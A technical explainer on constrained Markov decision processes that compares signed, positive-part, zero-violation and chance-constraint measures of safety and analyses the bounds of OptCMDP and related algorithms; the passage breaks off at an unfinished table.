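# What regret and violation bounds for constrained MDPs guarantee

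## Constrained decision processes and how violations are counted

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, a cost, and the goal is to find the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the classic treatment, and CMDPs have since become a common way to express safety requirements in reinforcement learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that should reach its destination in the least time without crossing the middle of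 the road. The reward reflects travel time, and the cost reflects crossings.

The process is usually unknown in advance, so the agent has to learn a good policy while acting. For algorithms that do this, theorists prove one bound on the reward lost while learning (the regret) and another on how far the algorithm exceeds the cost limit (the constraint violation). Papers tend to present the second bound as a safety guarantee, which it is, but only for expected cost, the average over every episode a policy could produce. That average can equal the limit even when a large share of episodes exceed it.

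### The model

An episode, or trajectory, is a run of H steps, and every episode begins in the same state. At step h, the agent is in state s, one of S states, and takes action a, one of A actions. It earns a reward with mean rₕ(s,a) and incurs a cost with mean cₕ(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state s′ with probability pₕ(s′|s,a). A policy π gives the probability πₕ(a|s) of taking action a in state s at step h.

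Chance enters twice, through the agent's own draws from its policy and through the environment's transitions, so one policy can produce many different episodes. The realised cost is the total that one episode actually incurred. The expected cost C(π) is the average of that total over all the episodes π could produce, each weighted by its probability, and R(π) is the same average for reward. The constrained problem is then:

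maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. Some papers turn the signs around. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, minimise a main cost where others maximise a reward, and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, ask that a "constraint reward" stay above a threshold. Both also treat several limits at once. None of this changes the substance, and a single limit is enough to show everything that follows.

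Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to state a safety requirement and put a limit on expected cost among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience, because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward and the tools for one work on the other.

### Why the known problem is a linear program

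Suppose for now that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all known. Written in terms of π, the problem is awkward, because the probability of an episode is a product of H action probabilities and C(π) is a complicated polynomial. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability that it visits each state and takes each action at each step:

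qₕ(s,a) = P(state s and action a at step h, under π).

The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs of the single steps, and the expected cost of a step is the sum over all pairs of the probability of the pair times its cost. Hence

C(π) = Σ qₕ(s,a) cₕ(s,a), summed over all h, s and a,

and the same holds for R(π) with r in place of c. Both are linear in q. An arbitrary table of numbers q does not belong to any policy, of course, but the conditions under which it does are linear too. All entries must be non-negative. At step 1 the entries for each state must add up to the probability of starting there. And at every later step the probability of being in s must equal the total probability of arriving in s:

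Σₐ qₕ(s,a) = Σ pₕ₋₁(s|s′,a′) qₕ₋₁(s′,a′), where the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a′.

This last condition is called flow conservation. The constrained problem therefore maximizes a linear function under linear equalities and inequalities, which makes it a linear program. As Efroni and colleagues note, it has on the order of SAH variables and constraints, and standard solvers handle it. Dividing qₕ(s,a) by the sum of qₕ(s,b) over all actions b recovers the policy πₕ(a|s).

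One might worry that this search is too narrow. The policies so far look only at the current state and the step number, and perhaps an agent that remembers the whole episode could do better. Under an expected-cost limit it cannot. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves this for the discounted version of the problem, and the argument carries over to H steps. Take any policy with memory, compute its occupancy measure, and build a memoryless policy from it by the division above. The two have the same state probabilities at step 1, since nobody has acted yet. If their occupancies agree at one step, flow conservation gives them the same state probabilities at the next, and the division gives them the same action probabilities there. So the two occupancy measures are identical, and with them expected reward and expected cost. (What the two policies need not share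 is the distribution of the total cost, a point that will matter shortly.)

In a constrained MDP, the agent may have to randomise. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, which can be found by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. This fails with a cost limit, because whether the limit allows an action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere. The same blog post gives a two-state example. From the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 in the main reward and −1 in a second reward whose average must not fall below 0. Starting in the right state earns 1 in both. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and only the first step counts, always moving right gives the second reward an average of −0.6, which breaks the limit. The best deterministic policy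 is therefore to stay, which earns an average main reward of 0.2. A policy that moves right from the left state a quarter of the time meets the limit exactly and earns 0.4.

The agent needs little randomisation. For long-run average reward and cost, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that the agent never has to randomise in more states than there are limits, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a related result for discounted sums. The H-step program shows why. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, and a corner has no more non-zero variables than there are binding constraints. Each state the policy can reach at a given step accounts for one flow equation and needs at least one action. A single cost limit therefore leaves room for only one extra action in the whole policy, so the agent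 has to randomise between two actions in at most one state at one step. If randomisation is forbidden, deciding whether any policy satisfies two limits is already NP-hard, as the blog post shows by a reduction from the problem of finding a route that visits every vertex of a graph once.

### Learning over K episodes

Now let p, r and c be unknown. The agent plays K episodes. Before episode k it chooses a policy πₖ using everything it has observed so far, then runs πₖ for H steps and records the trajectory. It observes rewards and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits. This is called bandit feedback, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) adopts it explicitly. The agent therefore has to try actions to learn their costs, and some of those costs will be high.

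Let π* be an optimal policy of the constrained problem. The reward regret is the total expected reward the agent gives up by not playing π* from the start:

Regret(K) = Σₖ (R(π*) − R(πₖ)).

A typical theorem bounds this by Õ(√K), which means √K times a constant that depends on S, A and H, up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode then shrinks roughly like 1/√K. Such theorems hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed chance that unrepresentative data make the bound fail.

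Individual terms of the regret can be negative, because a policy that breaks the cost limit can earn more reward than π*. The surplus then offsets regret from other episodes, so some papers, including *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, replace each negative term with zero. The same choice arises for violations, where it matters more.

### Three counts of violation

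The weakest count in common use is the signed violation:

Signed(K) = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − τ).

An episode played with a policy whose expected cost is 1 below the limit offsets an episode played with a policy whose expected cost is 1 above it. Liu and colleagues set the total to zero if it is negative, but episodes still offset each other within the sum. Müller and colleagues point out that if an algorithm alternates between policies that exceed the limit and policies equally far below it, this count can be exactly zero although the algorithm is unsafe in every second episode. They compare this to a driver who crashes into a wall and drives over-cautiously the next time. An overlapping group, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, had already written in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that they do not consider such behaviour safe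 in practice. The count is still used because for years it was the only one anybody could bound for a whole family of efficient algorithms, which adjust a penalty on cost from episode to episode and tend to oscillate around the limit.

The positive-part violation removes the offsetting:

Positive(K) = Σₖ [C(πₖ) − τ]₊, where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Cautious episodes now contribute nothing, so they cannot offset violations in other episodes. If the sum is at most B, then at most B/ε episodes used a policy whose expected cost exceeded the limit by ε or more. For example, if B = 100, at most 1,000 of K = 10,000 episodes used a policy that exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more in expectation.

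The strongest requirement is zero violation. Liu and colleagues define it as

P(C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ.

With high probability, the agent never plays a policy whose expected cost is above the limit, from the first episode on.

Each of these implies the weaker ones. If every policy meets the limit, every term of the positive-part sum is zero, so zero violation gives a positive-part violation of 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. Since [x]₊ is never smaller than x, the signed sum cannot exceed the positive-part sum. Efroni and colleagues note this second implication when they introduce the two counts, and add that the reverse fails because of what they call "error cancellations". The alternating policies are an example. The first implication does not reverse either. An algorithm that overshoots by 1 in each of its first √K episodes and meets the limit from then on has a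 positive-part violation of √K, a good rate by the standards of most papers, but it does not have zero violation.

Violation bounds with the same rate can use different counts. Liu and colleagues compare earlier algorithms in a table with a single column for constraint violation, which lists a bound of order H²√(S³AK) for four algorithms from Efroni and colleagues. In Efroni and colleagues' paper, two of those bounds apply to the positive-part sum and the other two only to the signed sum.

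A bound on one count can also be extended to the next with little change to the algorithm. The algorithm in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) cycles through several policies, and its main theorem allows violations to cancel across episodes. An appendix bounds the count without cancellation by order √K, up to logarithms, mainly by drawing one of the same policies at random for each episode, with fixed probabilities, instead of cycling through them. In the simplest case, one policy has expected cost τ + 1 and another τ − 1. An agent that alternates them has a positive-part violation of K/2. If it tosses a fair coin before each episode, and the coin counts as part of the policy, then the expected cost is exactly τ every time, so the positive-part violation is zero and the zero-violation condition holds. But the agent still plays the higher-cost policy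 in about half of its episodes, and on average exactly as many episodes end above the limit as before.

The coin example works because all three counts are computed from the expected cost C(πₖ). They differ in how they add it up over episodes, and none of them measures the realised cost of an episode.

### Counting episodes instead

A requirement on realised cost needs a different quantity. The exceedance probability of a policy is the probability that the realised cost of one episode is above the limit:

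P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H > τ, under π),

where each term is the cost actually paid at that step. A chance constraint is the requirement that this probability be at most some allowed level α. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists constraints of this kind beside the expected-cost ones as the two main types of limit on cumulative cost. Its example of a cumulative limit is an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. That case makes the difference plain. A car whose average consumption just equals its battery capacity will, on a good many trips, stop by the roadside.

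Wachi and colleagues define two closely related constraints. Their joint chance constraint bounds the probability that an episode ever enters a set of unsafe states. It is a chance constraint in the sense above if each visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0. Their almost-sure cumulative constraint requires the realised cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, which is the case α = 0.

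The probabilities δ and α are easy to confuse. In a zero-violation theorem, δ is the probability that learning goes wrong, so that in at least one of the K episodes the agent plays a policy whose expected cost is over the limit. In a chance constraint, α is the probability that a single episode goes over the limit even if the process is fully known, so making δ smaller does not change α. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guarantees safety throughout learning with high probability, for robots and other systems with continuous states. It requires that at every episode the expected cost of the current policy, averaged over the starting state and the random noise in the motion, be within the limit. The high probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics, not for how often a single run exceeds the limit.

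### Three routes with the same expected cost

We can quantify the gap with a small example in which an episode has H = 10 steps. The agent chooses one of three routes in the first step, which has cost 0. Each of the nine later steps has cost 0 or 1, and the cost limit is τ = 2.

- Route one always costs 2.
- Route two costs 3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise nothing.
- Route three costs 8 with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing.

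The randomness comes from the environment (traffic, for example), and the agent cannot influence it after the first step. The three routes have expected costs of 2, 3 × 2/3 = 2, and 8 × 1/4 = 2. Suppose three agents each play 10,000 episodes, each taking a different route.

| Route | Expected cost | Signed violation | Positive-part violation | Zero violation? | Exceedance probability | Episodes above the limit, on average |
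|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 2/3 | 6,667 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1/4 | 2,500 |

All three agents have zero violations by every count. The example also doesn't depend on learning, since the agents could know the process completely, with δ equal to 0. If the routes give the same reward, all three agents are optimal and have no regret. If route three gives slightly more, it becomes the unique solution of the constrained problem, and an algorithm with a good regret bound will converge to it.

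Exceedance probability is also incomplete, because it measures how often episodes exceed the limit but not by how much. Route two exceeds the limit far more often than route three, but only by 1 each time, for a total excess cost of about 6,667 units over the 10,000 episodes. Route three exceeds it by 6 each time, for a total of about 15,000 units. Which is worse depends on what the cost represents. Route two is worse if any episode total above 2 means a flat battery, but route three may be worse if the units are minutes of exposure to something toxic.

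An even smaller case shows why a linear program over occupancy measures cannot distinguish the routes. Suppose there is one state and two steps, each step offers an action that costs 1 and an action that costs 0, and the limit is 1. One agent tosses a fair coin at the first step and repeats its choice at the second. Another tosses the coin at the first step and then does the opposite. A third tosses a new coin at each step. All three take the costly action with probability 1/2 at each step, so they share one occupancy measure and an expected cost of 1. The agent that repeats its choice exceeds the limit half of the time, the one that tosses a new coin does so a quarter of the time, and the one that alternates never does. The probability of exceeding the limit depends on whether the costs fall in the same episodes, but the occupancy measure contains only the probability of a cost at each step.

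The earlier result that memory is useless holds for expected cost, but the alternating agent has to remember its first action to stay under the limit every time.

The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) follow the same pattern. In one test problem, the agent can go left any number of times before it goes right, and each left move earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only expected damage must be at most 5, the policy the paper derives as optimal goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average. But the number of left moves under the second policy follows a geometric distribution, so the histogram of damage per episode is widely spread for that policy and has a single bar for the first. Under the second policy, the probability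 of more than 5 units of damage is (5/6)⁶, about 33%, and the probability of more than 10 is (5/6)¹¹, about 13%.

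## Optimistic planning and why it oversteps the limit

An agent that knew the transition probabilities, rewards and costs could solve the linear program above once and play the resulting policy in every episode. An agent that doesn't know them has to use estimates, and solving the program with the averages observed so far can fail. An estimated ordinary MDP always has a best policy, but noise can raise the estimated costs in a constrained MDP enough that no policy meets the limit. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, give this as the reason substituting the estimated transitions for the true ones doesn't work here. Even when some policies meet the limit under the estimates, the best policy for the true MDP may not be one of them.

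Efroni and colleagues address the feasibility problem with optimism, which means planning with the most favourable estimate the data allow. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, adapts UCRL2, a 2010 algorithm for ordinary MDPs, to problems with cost limits. Optimism solves the feasibility problem completely, but it also causes OptCMDP to exceed the cost limits.

### One episode of OptCMDP

Before each episode, the agent counts the number n of earlier episodes in which it took action a in state s at step h. For each triple (s, a, h), it computes the average observed reward r̄, the average observed cost c̄, and the share p̄(s′) of those visits that led to each next state s′.

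It then puts an interval around every average. For costs and rewards, the half-width is

w = √(L/n), with L = 2 ln(12SAHK/δ) for a single limit.

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of n numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its mean. For transitions, the half-width is

2√(p̄(1 − p̄)L′/n) + 14L′/(3n), with L′ = ln(6SAHK/δ),

from a version of Bernstein's inequality that gives narrower intervals when p̄ is close to 0 or 1. The logarithms are there so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values in all K episodes at once.

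Next the agent replaces each average cost with the bottom of its interval, c̃ = c̄ − w, and each average reward with the top of its interval. Letting the planner choose any cost inside the interval would gain nothing, because a policy that meets the limit at a higher assumed cost also meets it at the lowest.

Transitions are harder. No single set of transition probabilities is the most favourable one, since that depends on which next states are good, and this in turn depends on what the policy does when it gets there. So the planner has to choose the transitions p̃ together with the policy. In the linear program of the last section this would multiply two unknowns, p̃ and the occupancy measure q, and the program would stop being linear. Efroni and colleagues get around this with a larger table of unknowns, the probability of being in s at step h, taking a, and then arriving in s′:

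zₕ(s,a,s′) = p̃ₕ(s′|s,a) qₕ(s,a).

In terms of z, everything is linear again:

- The expected cost is the sum of zₕ(s,a,s′) c̃ₕ(s,a) over all entries, and it must be at most τ.
- Flow conservation holds as before, with the sum of zₕ(s,a,s′) over a and s′ as the probability of being in s at step h, and the sum of zₕ₋₁(s′,a,s) over s′ and a as the probability of arriving there.
- Each entry zₕ(s,a,s′) must lie between p̄ − β and p̄ + β times the sum of zₕ(s,a,y) over all next states y, where β is the half-width for that transition. Since p̄ and β are plain numbers by this point, this is a linear condition too.

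This is the extended linear program. It has on the order of S²AH unknowns and as many conditions, each about S times the number in the program for a known process. Dividing zₕ(s,a,s′) by its sum over next states gives the optimal solution's transitions p̃. The sum is q, from which the policy follows as before.

The agent plays that policy for one episode, records the states, actions, rewards and costs, updates its counts and averages, and starts again.

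### The best policy is always available

If all the intervals contain the true values, the optimal policy π* is feasible for the extended program in every episode. The program allows the true transitions because they lie inside their intervals. Each lowered cost is at most the true cost and occupancies are never negative, so under those transitions the assumed expected cost of π* is at most its true expected cost, which is at most τ.

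The same argument works for any policy that meets the limit, so the program always accepts every policy that is truly within the limit. The program therefore always has a solution, and the estimated reward of that solution is at least R(π*), the reward of π*. This gives the regret bound, because the agent's true reward can fall short of R(π*) by at most the amount it was overestimated, and the overestimate shrinks as data come in.

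The program maximizes reward over an accepted set of policies that is larger than the set that actually meets the limit. Policies that slightly exceed the limit are accepted because their costs are underestimated. Where the limit prevents higher reward, these policies look best.

A one-step problem shows the size of the effect. The agent either waits, which earns nothing and costs nothing, or acts, which earns 1 and costs 0.8 on average. The limit is 0.4, so the best policy acts half the time. Suppose the agent knows everything except the cost of acting, and suppose its observed average happens to be exactly 0.8. The program then lets it act with probability 0.4/(0.8 − w), or always if that ratio is above 1. With K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula for w gives:

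| Times the agent has acted | Half-width w | Assumed cost of acting | Probability of acting | True expected cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 220 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| about 880 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| about 3,540 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| about 14,150 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to w, but the expected cost approaches the limit only from above. As long as the interval contains 0.8, the assumed cost is at most 0.8 and the agent acts at least half the time. So with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the 100,000 policies has an expected cost below the limit, and in general all of them are over it. A violation total that grows slower than K means that the average overshoot goes to zero. It doesn't mean that overshooting becomes rare. (Adding w to the cost instead of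 subtracting it would keep the agent on the safe side, which is the idea behind the algorithms with zero violation.)

### From interval widths to √K

The proof of the violation bound makes the table's pattern general. Write C̃ₖ(πₖ) for the expected cost that the program assigned to the policy of episode k, using lowered costs and the transitions p̃. Then

C(πₖ) − τ = [C(πₖ) − C̃ₖ(πₖ)] + [C̃ₖ(πₖ) − τ].

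The second bracket is never positive, because the program enforces the limit on its own estimate. So the overshoot in episode k is at most the size of the first bracket, which is the error in the program's estimate for the chosen policy.

A standard identity, the value difference lemma, breaks this error into steps. If the same policy runs in two models, the difference in expected cost is the sum of the one-step errors, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true model:

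C(πₖ) − C̃ₖ(πₖ) = E[ Σₕ (cₕ − c̃ₕ)(sₕ,aₕ) + Σₕ Σ_s′ (pₕ − p̃ₕ)(s′|sₕ,aₕ) Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) ].

Here Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) is the program's estimate of the cost from s′ to the end of the episode, which is at most of order H. The average is over what the agent actually does, so an error about a state it never reaches contributes nothing. Errors about the states it does reach get smaller because each visit adds an observation.

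The cost error at a visited pair is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithms. The error in the probability of a single next state s′ is of order √(p(s′)/n), and each such error can be multiplied by as much as H. If a pair has at most 𝒩 possible next states, the sum of √p(s′) over them is at most √𝒩 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the probabilities add up to 1. The transition error at a visited pair is therefore of order H√(𝒩/n). It dominates the cost error, so an agent that observes costs perfectly would have nearly the same bound.

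What remains is to add 1/√n over all visits. Fix a step h. A pair that the agent visits N times at this step contributes 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. The agent makes K visits at this step in all, spread over SA pairs, and the sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, K/(SA) to each pair. That gives at most 2√(SAK) for one step and 2H√(SAK) for all H steps. Multiplying by the H√𝒩 from the transition error gives a total of order

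H²√(𝒩SAK).

(There is one gap to close. The identity averages over the visits a policy is expected to make, while the widths shrink with the visits the agent has in fact made. The proof therefore also requires that no count fall far below half its expected value, and reserves a third of δ for the chance that one does.)

The bound covers the positive-part violation because the argument bounds each episode's overshoot before summing over episodes. The published proof of this step has a small gap because it assumes the first bracket is never negative. The bracket can be negative because the program uses one set of transitions for both reward and cost, and the set that is best for reward may overestimate the cost. The result still holds because the lemma used in the proof bounds the absolute value of the error.

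### Theorem 3 and the symbol 𝒩

In the notation used here, the theorem reads: with probability at least 1 − δ, the positive-part violation of OptCMDP is at most

Õ( √(S𝒩H⁴K) + (√𝒩 + H)H²SA ),

and the positive-part regret has the same bound. The second term doesn't depend on K. It pays for the early episodes, when the agent has seen many pairs rarely or never and the intervals are too wide to be useful. Müller and colleagues describe the √K rate for positive-part regret as optimal, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* credits the algorithm as the first with sublinear bounds on both positive-part counts.

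The leading term is missing a factor of A under the root that the counting argument gives. The lemma on the sum of 1/√n includes this factor, but the last line of the proof drops it. The definition of 𝒩 is also ambiguous. The paper defines it as the maximum number of non-zero transition probabilities across all state-action pairs, which could mean the number of possible next states of a single pair, at most S, or the number of non-zero entries in the whole transition table of one step, at most S²A. The proofs need only the first. Liu and colleagues used the second and replaced 𝒩 by S²A, which gave the H²√(S³AK) in their table. Their larger 𝒩 happens to restore the missing A. With 𝒩 at most S and the A restored, the leading term is H²√(S²AK), smaller by a factor of √S. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues get the matching figure when they convert the result into a number of episodes.

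### A smaller program with a larger constant

The extended program has to be solved before every episode, and its size is the main practical objection to OptCMDP. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, S²AH is a billion unknowns. The second algorithm in the paper, OptCMDP-bonus, plans with the estimated transitions p̄ as they stand and moves all the uncertainty into the costs and rewards. It lowers each cost by

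b = w + H × (the sum of the transition half-widths over all next states),

and raises each reward by the same amount. The second part of b is the most that errors in the transitions could add to the cost of the remaining steps. The planner then solves an ordinary program with on the order of SAH unknowns, a million in this example. The optimal policy still satisfies the constraint in every episode, by much the same argument as before, and the leading term of the bound is unchanged.

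The term that doesn't depend on K worsens to S²H⁴A(𝒩H + S). Subtracting b can make an assumed cost very negative for a pair the agent has hardly visited, since b contains a multiple of H. The assumed total cost of an episode can then be as low as about −√S·H², although no real cost is below 0. In ordinary MDPs this is easy to fix by working backwards from the last step and replacing any negative total with 0. Working backwards is not possible when there is a cost limit, and Efroni and colleagues could not find a way to make the same correction inside a linear program over occupancy measures. They left open whether an efficient method exists.

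For S = 5, A = 3, H = 10 and 𝒩 = 5, the term that doesn't depend on K is about 18,000 for OptCMDP and about 41 million for OptCMDP-bonus. The leading term H²√(S²AK) exceeds 41 million only after about 2.3 billion episodes. These are upper bounds, so the actual violation may be much lower for both algorithms.

### The bound in numbers

The same small problem shows how many episodes the leading term requires. Its average over K episodes is at most ε once K is at least H⁴S³A/ε² in the form Liu and colleagues use, or H⁴S²A/ε² in the tighter form. Without constants and logarithms:

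| Average violation at most | From H²√(S³AK) | From H²√(S²AK) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 million episodes | 0.75 million episodes |
| 0.1 | 375 million episodes | 75 million episodes |

The problem has five states. Since H = 10, an average violation of 1 is a tenth of the maximum cost of an episode.

The table omits constants that would make its entries larger. At K = 3.75 million and δ = 0.05, the transition half-width contains a factor 2√L′ of about 10. The number of episodes grows with the square of the half-width, so restoring this factor alone multiplies every entry in the table by about 100.

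For short runs the bound is vacuous. With a limit of τ = 2, no policy can exceed the limit by more than 8 per episode, because an episode has only 10 steps and each costs at most 1. The bound H²√(S³AK) gives an average violation below 8 only after about 58,600 episodes.

The bound guarantees almost nothing about a single episode. At 375 million episodes it caps the total violation at 37.5 million. An agent could satisfy the bound by playing about 4.7 million episodes in which every step costs 1 and meeting the limit in all the others. It could also satisfy the bound by playing a policy with an expected cost of 2.1 in every episode, and if that policy costs exactly 2.1 every time, every episode ends above the limit. The bound also allows the last episode to be among the worst, since the agent may turn to a poorly explored action late, once its estimates for more familiar actions are no longer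 inflated. An episode that adds nothing to the violation may still end above the limit, as with route two earlier.

If an agent stops after K episodes and picks one of its K policies with equal probability, its expected cost is at most τ plus the average violation, where the expectation is over both the choice of policy and the episode.

### PAC bounds

Other results, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, bound the number of bad episodes instead of the total violation. For constrained problems, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy earns at least R(π*) − ε and has an expected cost of at most τ + ε. A policy that is over the limit by ε can therefore count as a success.

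The algorithms are closely related to OptCMDP. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses the same extended program over state, action and next state, and proves that at most Õ(SA𝒩²H²/ε²) episodes miss the reward or the cost target by more than ε, where 𝒩 is again the number of possible next states. Online-CRL, the online algorithm of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, has a bound of Õ(S²AH²/ε²) such episodes. In the five-state problem with ε = 0.1, the Online-CRL bound is 750,000 episodes, a hundred times fewer than the 75 million in the table. This factor of a hundred is H², and HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out that the regret approach of Efroni and colleagues loses exactly this factor when converted to a PAC bound. The 2020 bound can be smaller when transitions are sparse, and is 600,000 episodes if each state-action pair leads to at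 most two states.

A PAC bound caps the number of episodes that exceed the limit by more than ε, however long the agent runs, whereas a √K bound lets that number keep growing. But a PAC bound doesn't cap how far those episodes exceed the limit, and it lets all the others exceed it by up to ε indefinitely. With ε = 0.1, ten million further episodes can add a million units of violation without raising the PAC count. Bounds that hold for every ε at once avoid this, and *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) proves one for a different type of algorithm.

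The same 2021 paper also has a result with its constants written out, which is rare in this literature. It concerns an agent that can request a sample of any state-action pair it likes, without having to get there first. To find one policy that is within ε, it needs at most

(256/ε²) S²AH³ ln(12(I + 2)SAH/δ)

samples in total, where I is the number of limits. For the five-state problem with one limit, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 22 billion samples. The constant and the logarithm together account for a factor of almost 3,000.

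Both algorithms learn much faster on easy problems than the worst-case figures suggest. The paper tests them on a 3 × 3 grid and a 5 × 5 grid with a budget on moves to the right, and on a 3 × 3 grid with a bad square that the agent should never enter. Both reach the optimal reward within the plotted range, which ends at between 5,000 and 12,000 samples. Online-CRL does consistently better on both reward and violation, even though it can't choose its samples freely, probably because it spends them on the pairs that matter, according to the paper. The theorems still guarantee only the worst-case figures, and a few grids with at most 25 squares don't show how the algorithms behave on harder problems.

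HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers expected cost and does not constrain individual sample paths, so the system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. In a power grid, that may be enough to trip the breakers.

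## Primal-dual learning and violations that cancel out

OptCMDP has a √K bound on the positive-part violation, but the agent has to solve a linear program with about S²AH unknowns before every episode. Primal-dual algorithms avoid the linear program by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and adjusting the weight between episodes. Each episode then requires little more computation than one backward pass through the steps, and Müller and colleagues note that most modern deep reinforcement learning methods for CMDPs work this way. But adjusting the weight tends to move the agent back and forth across the limit, which is why the early bounds cover only the signed violation.

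### The Lagrangian

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost into a single number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ).

For a fixed λ, L is the expected total of r − λc, apart from the constant λτ. The agent can therefore find the best policy by solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, working backwards from the last step.

Let D(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. D(λ) is never below R(π*), because π* is one of those policies and meets the limit, so the λ term cannot reduce its reward. Strong duality means that the smallest D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is exactly R(π*). It holds because the constrained problem is a linear program in the occupancy measure, and a linear program with an optimal solution has a dual with the same optimal value.

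Suppose that at the start of an episode of H = 4 steps, the agent chooses between a risky course with reward 1 and cost 4 and a safe course with reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on expected cost is 2, so the best policy takes the risky course with probability 1/2 and has expected reward 1/2. With multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is 1 − 2λ for the risky course and 2λ for the safe one. The dual function D(λ) is the larger of these two values, and its minimum is at λ* = 1/4, where both equal 1/2.

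This turns the constrained problem into a game in which one player chooses π to maximize L and the other chooses λ to minimize it. The pair (π*, λ*) is an equilibrium. Efroni and colleagues describe their algorithms as playing this game, with one update rule for each player.

At λ = 1/4, the risky course, the safe course and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian value, 1/2. An agent that always takes the risky course therefore achieves the same Lagrangian value as one that tosses a coin. So the optimal policy is a best response to the right multiplier, but not the only one.

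### How high the price can go

An algorithm needs some idea of how large λ* can be, and for this the theorems assume that a strictly safe policy π̄ exists, with C(π̄) < τ (Slater's condition). At the optimal price, no policy has a Lagrangian above R(π*). Applying this to π̄ gives R(π̄) + λ*(τ − C(π̄)) ≤ R(π*), and therefore

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π̄)) / (τ − C(π̄)).

Efroni and colleagues call the right-hand side ρ. It is the reward that the safe policy gives up per unit of slack, and its denominator is the safety gap, which we write as γ. In the example, γ = 2 and ρ = (1/2 − 0)/2 = 1/4, which equals λ*. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* uses ρ for the safety gap instead, so the two are easy to confuse.

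### OptDual-CMDP, OptPrimalDual-CMDP and OPDOP

OptDual-CMDP builds the same intervals around costs, rewards and transitions as OptCMDP. Before episode k it chooses a policy and a set of transitions from the intervals that together maximise the optimistic reward minus λₖ times the optimistic cost. Backward induction does this, with one extra choice for each state-action pair, namely which transitions in the interval lead to the best continuation. Then the algorithm changes the price:

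λₖ₊₁ = [λₖ + η (C̃ₖ(πₖ) − τ)]₊,

where C̃ₖ(πₖ) is the optimistic estimate of the expected cost and, for a single limit, the step size is η = ρ/(H√K). The price rises after a policy whose estimated cost is over the limit and falls after one whose estimated cost is under it.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP doesn't look for the best response at all. It evaluates the current policy under the current price and shifts probability towards the better actions:

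πₖ₊₁(a|s) is proportional to πₖ(a|s) exp(η′ Qₖ(s,a)),

where η′ is a second step size and Qₖ(s,a) is the estimated total of r − λₖc when the agent takes a in s and follows πₖ afterwards. It uses estimated transitions with bonuses, like OptCMDP-bonus. Because it works backwards step by step, it can replace negative cost totals with 0, the correction that Efroni and colleagues could not make inside a linear program. The very large constant of OptCMDP-bonus therefore disappears.

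Theorem 5 covers OptDual-CMDP and Theorem 6 covers OptPrimalDual-CMDP. For one limit, their leading terms, up to constants and logarithms, are:

| Algorithm | Signed regret | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|
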